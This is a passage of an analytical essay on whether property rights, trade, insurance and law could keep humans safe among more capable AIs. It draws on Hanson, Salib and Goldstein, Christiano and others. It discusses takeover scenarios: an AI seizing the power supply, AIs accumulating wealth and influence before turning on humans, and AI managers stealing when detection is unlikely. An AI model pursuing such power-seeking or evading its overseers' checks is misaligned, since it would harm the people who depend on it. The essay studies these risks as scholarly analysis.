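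Salib and Goldstein propose to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injury, as corporations can. No court could enforce a treaty between humans and AIs, because the winner of a war would control the courts. But a court can enforce a small bargain, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by a successful attack, and can keep trading.

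They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds the 5,000 from a successful attack only when *d* is below 0.06%. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. With a 0.1% chance of ending after each round, the series is worth 3,000, less than a successful attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, but no number of trades can make up for a discount or risk that is too large.

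War also remains possible in their model when the two sides can trade. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so peace requires each side to trust that the other will not strike first. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by giving both sides a shared expectation to settle on. As evidence that trade encourages peace, they cite Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious violence today, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases was vastly more capable than the other.

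One advantage of their argument over Hanson's is that it does not depend on there being many AIs. They treat all AIs as a single player, and they think copies of the first human-level AI might really act as one. But the argument still works only if the AI has something to fear from a war with humans and something to gain from trading with them.

### When humans have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep humans useful. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 instead, even though the accountant takes twice as long, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI might likewise hire humans to look after its computers so that it could use its computing time for something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein think humans could even become very rich if computing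 stayed scarce and humans used little of it.

This shows that trade can benefit both sides, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose an AI can do a job with an hour of computing that would otherwise earn it $5. It will pay a human at most $5 for the job. If computing becomes so cheap that the hour is worth 5 cents, it will pay at most 5 cents, which is too little to live on. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a related problem. Humans need energy to stay alive, so if the AI is short of energy, hiring them may use more of it than doing the work itself. Its best strategy would then be to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

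Humans could still sell land and other resources, but Salib and Goldstein say their argument fails once those have changed hands and human labor has no value. Hanson's later period begins at about that point. His retirees live on what they own and have little left to sell, so their protection has to come from each AI's fear of being the next victim rather than from the gains from trade. That fear can't arise in a model that treats all the AIs as one player. Trade could keep the peace while humans are still useful, and rivalry among AIs could keep it afterward. But if the AIs had merged by then, neither would protect the retirees.

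Rights could also speed up the transfer of wealth and power to AIs. An AI that owns its earnings can invest them, whereas an AI that is property earns for its human owner. Hanson accepts in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that paid AIs might eventually control most capital. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for giving AIs a stake in the legal system, and pointed out that the US government still governs Apple. One reader replied that governments have always depended on human workers. The reader could think of few if any groups that had kept their political power after losing all their economic power, and mentioned the European aristocracy as a warning. AIs that paid most of the taxes could get the law changed, so they might not need to rob anyone.

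To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, and they think AIs can do without the vote. Hanson expects cheap copying to hold AI wages close to the cost of running the AIs, which would slow the transfer. But AIs that earned so little would have few savings to protect, and so less reason to defend anyone's property. If they earned much more, they would have a stake in property law, but also the money to lobby for changes to it.

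## What property would secure for humans

Even if AIs fully respected property rights, humans' security would depend on what they owned. Hanson worked this out in most detail for a world of ems, where he expected owners to grow rich very quickly while wages fell too low for a human to live on.

### Income when wages disappear

In the economy of *The Age of Em*, a firm that wants another engineer can rent a computer and copy an existing engineer onto it. Firms keep doing this as long as a copy earns more than its computer costs, so wages fall toward that cost. Hanson thinks competition among about a thousand scanned people, plus a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring almost all wages within about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Trillions of ems would then work for most of their waking hours. They would live in beautiful virtual surroundings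 and never need to feel hungry or ill, but they would have little money to spare.

Hanson notes that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replied on Econlib that hearing this would not make any middle-class American parent feel better about a child's future. A human who had to compete with ems would be worse off than those earlier humans, because a wage that covers an em's computer might not cover a human's food and housing.

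Cheap copying also makes the economy grow fast. Today people can build machines much faster than they can raise and train workers, so there are soon too few workers to use extra machines. That limit disappears once factories can make workers as quickly as equipment. Hanson estimates that the em economy would double in a month or less, based partly on earlier jumps in growth and partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods.

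Ordinary AI could push wages down in the same way, though perhaps not at first. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines start with the few jobs they do best, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. In IEEE Spectrum, he gave the example of the mass-produced car, which raised the pay of designers and machinists in the 1920s and lowered that of saddle makers. Wages can fall once machines take over most jobs. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from the research group Epoch AI, adds that AIs may multiply much faster than railroads and other physical capital, so each additional worker would have less to work with and add less to output.

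Owners would do far better, because Hanson expects the value of their assets to double about as fast as the economy. Suppose a woman needs $2,000 at the end of each month and her investments double monthly. If she starts with $2,100, she has $2,200 left after one month and $2,800 after three, and she will soon be rich. If she starts with $1,900, she cannot pay her bills in the fifth month. At a return of 5% a year, she would need about $480,000 to live on the same income indefinitely. Modest savings are therefore enough in such a boom, provided that prices hold steady and the savings grow with the economy. But someone with no savings gets nothing from the boom. Hanson accepted in 2016 that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

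In his April 2023 essay for Quillette, he divided the world into three groups:

- the AIs themselves
- the people who own AIs, or own what AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land
- everyone else

If all three groups save at similar rates and lose similar amounts to theft, Hanson expects the AIs and the owners to gain wealth relative to everyone else as AI improves. Almost everyone alive is in that last group. A sudden change would destroy most people's ability to earn a living, which is most of what they have. Hanson did not think such a change was the most likely course, but he thought it likely enough to plan for.

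Property rights alone would secure little for the many Americans who own little. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and most of that is their own homes. A cheap house provides shelter but contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Its land may not help much either, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Ordinary savers also cannot buy shares in some of the fastest-growing companies, because those companies are private.

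Poor countries could be in a worse position. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and methods made their workers much more productive. Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or stop once human labor is no longer needed. Each country's income would then be roughly proportional to the capital it started with, and a law that protected everyone's property equally would protect that inequality.

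### Insurance against losing most jobs

Hanson proposes that people who live on wages acquire a claim on capital before they need it. His scheme, described in Overcoming Bias' *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, first defines precisely the disaster being insured against, such as the share of people in the labor force falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. A financial firm then sets aside shares in global funds of stocks, bonds and real estate, and splits each share into two certificates. The first becomes the full share if the disaster happens by that date, and otherwise the second does.

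Workers buy the certificates that pay if the jobs disappear, and investors buy the ones that pay if the jobs survive. If a share costs $100 and the worker's certificate costs $5, the investor pays $95 and gets the whole share if the jobs survive. No insurer can go bankrupt, because the assets that would pay the claims are already set aside. Spreading those assets around the world also protects a worker whose own country has little of the new industry.

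Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year, which buys a payout of one year's wages. That would be plenty if assets then doubled every month. If they earned 5% a year, replacing the wage for good would take $600,000, and the insurance would cost about $6,000 a year, a fifth of the worker's pay. The scheme is therefore cheap only if the loss of jobs comes with an economic boom. Under Hanson's sample definition, the insurance also would not pay out if labor force participation fell steadily from 60% to 5% over 30 years, or if it dropped suddenly to 12%.

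Getting people covered is the harder problem. Hanson says he has persuaded none of the people he knows who worry about AI to pursue the idea, and that regulations may prevent firms from selling such certificates to workers. He suggests that technology companies could buy them for their employees, and cities or regions for their citizens. A low-paid worker could insure a small wage for a small premium, but children and people without jobs have no wage to pay it from. At Hanson's price, covering 85 million people, about a quarter of the American population, for $30,000 each would cost roughly $25 billion a year. A rich government could afford that, but it would be public spending, and poorer governments would need help from abroad.

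Zvi Mowshowitz objected that an insured person still suffers if mass unemployment damages society. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people were insured. This is true, but his scheme then depends on wide coverage, which is unlikely if individuals buy their own insurance.

Others would rely on taxes. Mechanize, the company where Assadi works, notes in *Life after work* that countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare as they became richer. It thinks the risk of destitution is small for citizens of rich democracies, though people elsewhere who own almost nothing might starve. On the podcast Justified Posteriors, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes retraining and wage insurance for workers who can find new jobs. If the jobs do not come back, she proposes a cash payment to the public, funded by a small tax on the digital sector. Trammell thinks only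 a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous.

Hanson objects to local taxes because AI industry may cluster in a few places, leaving most governments with little to tax. A worldwide tax would avoid this problem, but it would need far more political agreement than the insurance he proposes. It could at least apply to both human and AI fortunes, which would fit his advice against singling out artificial minds for heavy taxes.

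### Control over abler agents

People who own a share of the new economy would still need someone to manage it, and AIs would be the best candidates. In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how this could go wrong. People can train an AI by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because they can see whether he does, but it is harder to train one to help Bob work out whether he *should*. Christiano feared that AIs would become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, and that those measures would increasingly fail to reflect what people want. Advisers would convince investors that their money was doing good, and police would reduce the number of complaints by creating a false sense of security. Some AIs would also come to seek influence, and eventually humans might be unable to take back control.

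Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that economists have studied this kind of problem at length. An employer who cannot see all that an agent knows and does may have to let the agent keep a gain beyond ordinary pay, called an agency rent, and may get less of what she wanted. Economists have found that these problems get worse when, for example, results are noisy or agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents make them worse. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in those models are modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers. He doubted that more capable ministers would leave the child worse off, and suspected that the child would be better off with them.

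A small example shows what his argument needs. Suppose an AI manager could steal $100,000, and the chance that someone catches it is *p*. If caught, it returns the money and loses a job worth *R* more to it than its next best option. It does better by staying honest only if

*R* ≥ $100,000 × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The owner must let the manager keep a rent of $100,000 if *p* is 50%, and $900,000 if *p* is 10%. As Hanson would expect, the formula does not include intelligence. But a more intelligent manager may be harder to catch and may find more to steal, and either would raise the rent. Tougher penalties, or a deposit that the manager forfeits if caught, would lower it.

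Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the economic research in 2020 and concluded that it has little bearing on Christiano's fear. Christiano told them that his scenario requires only ordinary rents, which AIs could collect for years before using the accumulated wealth and influence against humans. Economists do not count such harm as a rent, just as they would not if an employee saved her wages, bought a gun and shot her employer.

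Carlier and Davidson also found that economists have rarely studied agents who are more capable than the people they work for. After a long search, which included asking specialists in contract theory, they found two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. In most models, the employer knows every action the agent could take. To show what this leaves out, Carlier and Davidson use an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine asked to reverse ocean acidification does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. In an economist's model, even a perfectly rational agent cannot do this unless the economist has listed the reaction among its options.

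One commenter replied that employers today are often unaware of what their staff could do, and that economists would have modeled this unawareness more if it explained much. That is a reasonable point about human staff, because other humans can usually imagine their options, but it is weaker for AIs that could think of things no human has. Hanson is right that nobody has shown that smarter agents take a larger share, but the models he relies on were not designed to test whether they do.

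Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed the example of child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne and probably his life to his protector, Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists find modest rents because they study places where courts and rivals punish agents who go too far. He also noted that advisers have deposed many adult monarchs, and a reader replied that the relevant question is whether child monarchs are deposed more often. Neither Hanson nor Armstrong made that comparison, but Armstrong's main point does not depend on it, because a court can punish only what it can detect and understand. Human owners would need AIs to audit their AI managers, and would have to trust those auditors or have rival auditors check them.

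Humans could also lose influence without anyone cheating them. Suppose humans and AIs each own half of everything. AI wealth doubles every month, while human wealth grows by only 90% a month because humans spend more of their returns. After two years, humans are almost five million times as rich as before, but their share of all wealth has fallen to about 23%. Hanson expects a shift in this direction if AIs are more patient or productive than humans.

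Even a rich minority has to live with rules that others make. A reader of Hanson's "Chalmers Reply #2" imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would subsidize existing humans for life but charge new ones the market price for air. Humans would lose no property, since nobody owns the atmosphere, but raising children might become impossibly expensive.

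### Whether the future would be worth having

Chalmers wanted to influence what AIs would care about. His ideal was AIs that people could prove would always have certain benign values, and whose successors would provably have them too. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, Hanson answered that even attempting this would require very strict controls, and that enforcing retirement and bequest contracts would be easier and safer. He admitted that courts now enforce few bequests that pay later generations to keep old loyalties, because people dislike letting the dead control the living. This part of his plan therefore needs new law as well as respect for existing law. It also has its own agency problem, since the dead cannot check whether their heirs are sincere.

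Chalmers replied that AIs would be so much more powerful than humans that Hanson's comparison with older and younger generations failed. Humans might not have enough to offer to make loyalty worthwhile, and AIs might have little incentive to respect human law. He pointed to what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. He wrote that both problems depend greatly on the AIs' values, so people who took Hanson's route would still have to keep those values within an appropriate range.

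Hanson answers the worry about incentives by arguing that AIs would obey the law out of fear of each other. Their values would then matter less, but they would still matter, because an AI that does not care about losing its property or its life has nothing to fear from a court. Chalmers is therefore right that law cannot entirely replace values, though Hanson's argument works for a much wider range of values than the one Chalmers hoped to prove.

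Katja Grace objected that law offers humans less than shared values could. The greater benefit would come from an AI that wants you to have what you want. Two people who each want only their own pleasure also have the same values in a sense, but neither gains much from this. Grace compared the benefit of trading with the world economy to the benefit of a world economy that wanted above all to please you. Hanson's retirees would get only the benefit of trade.

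Even so, Grace expected law to get most of the attention, and thought it should. Most people will not build the AIs they live among and will have no good way to check what those AIs value, but they can more easily check whether an AI has followed a simple rule. People already check on companies this way. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but could hardly tell whether its policy on breaks was the best one by everybody's values. Grace made an exception for an AI that quickly came to control everything, because its values would then decide the outcome.

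Hanson also denies that humans would keep shared values if they avoided AI. In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human cultures are very flexible and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, a pace that may rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People alive today might then live alongside descendants who have very different values and much more power. He concedes that a peaceful retirement is "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace. This weakens his own case for law as well as his opponents' case for values, because respect for old people's property is also part of a culture.

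Hanson discussed this with Grace and Mowshowitz in 2023, and the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased the conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace suggested that humans have core values, such as enjoying their lives, that last while others change. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness. He also expected AIs made for human customers to inherit many human concerns. This did not reassure Grace, who could imagine a future in which nobody experiences anything and a number in a ledger keeps rising. She thought such a future would lack whatever she cares about.

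Mowshowitz thought that an ancient Greek brought to the present would approve of most of it once the shock wore off, and on reflection might even accept the end of slavery. Hanson replied that the Greek would also find people neglecting his gods, their ancestors and their elders. Hanson doubted that argument had much to do with such changes, and thought that people's values mostly follow their circumstances.

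Carlsmith argues that if Hanson is right that, without interference, later humans will come to want things that people now would find worthless even after careful thought, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer it more. Whoever comes to exist is usually glad to have the values they have, so the fact that people now are glad the Greeks did not steer them does not answer this argument. Carlsmith thinks the better question is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after reflection. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily defend change this way, because he thinks reason plays so small a part in it.

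Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling later generations, and he wants to leave room for moral progress. But he argues that influencing them isn't always brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create someone who cares only about paperclips, and a bystander diverts it to a button that will create someone with moral principles, the bystander hasn't tampered with anyone's mind.

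Hanson's remaining objection, in Lantz's paraphrase, is that preventing value drift would require worldwide control and keep civilization inside the solar system, where it would slowly decay. He would rather have descendants who spread across many galaxies and seem very weird by present standards. This is a strong argument against trying to fix values permanently, but a much weaker one against Carlsmith's more modest aim of avoiding futures that people would still find worthless once they understood them.
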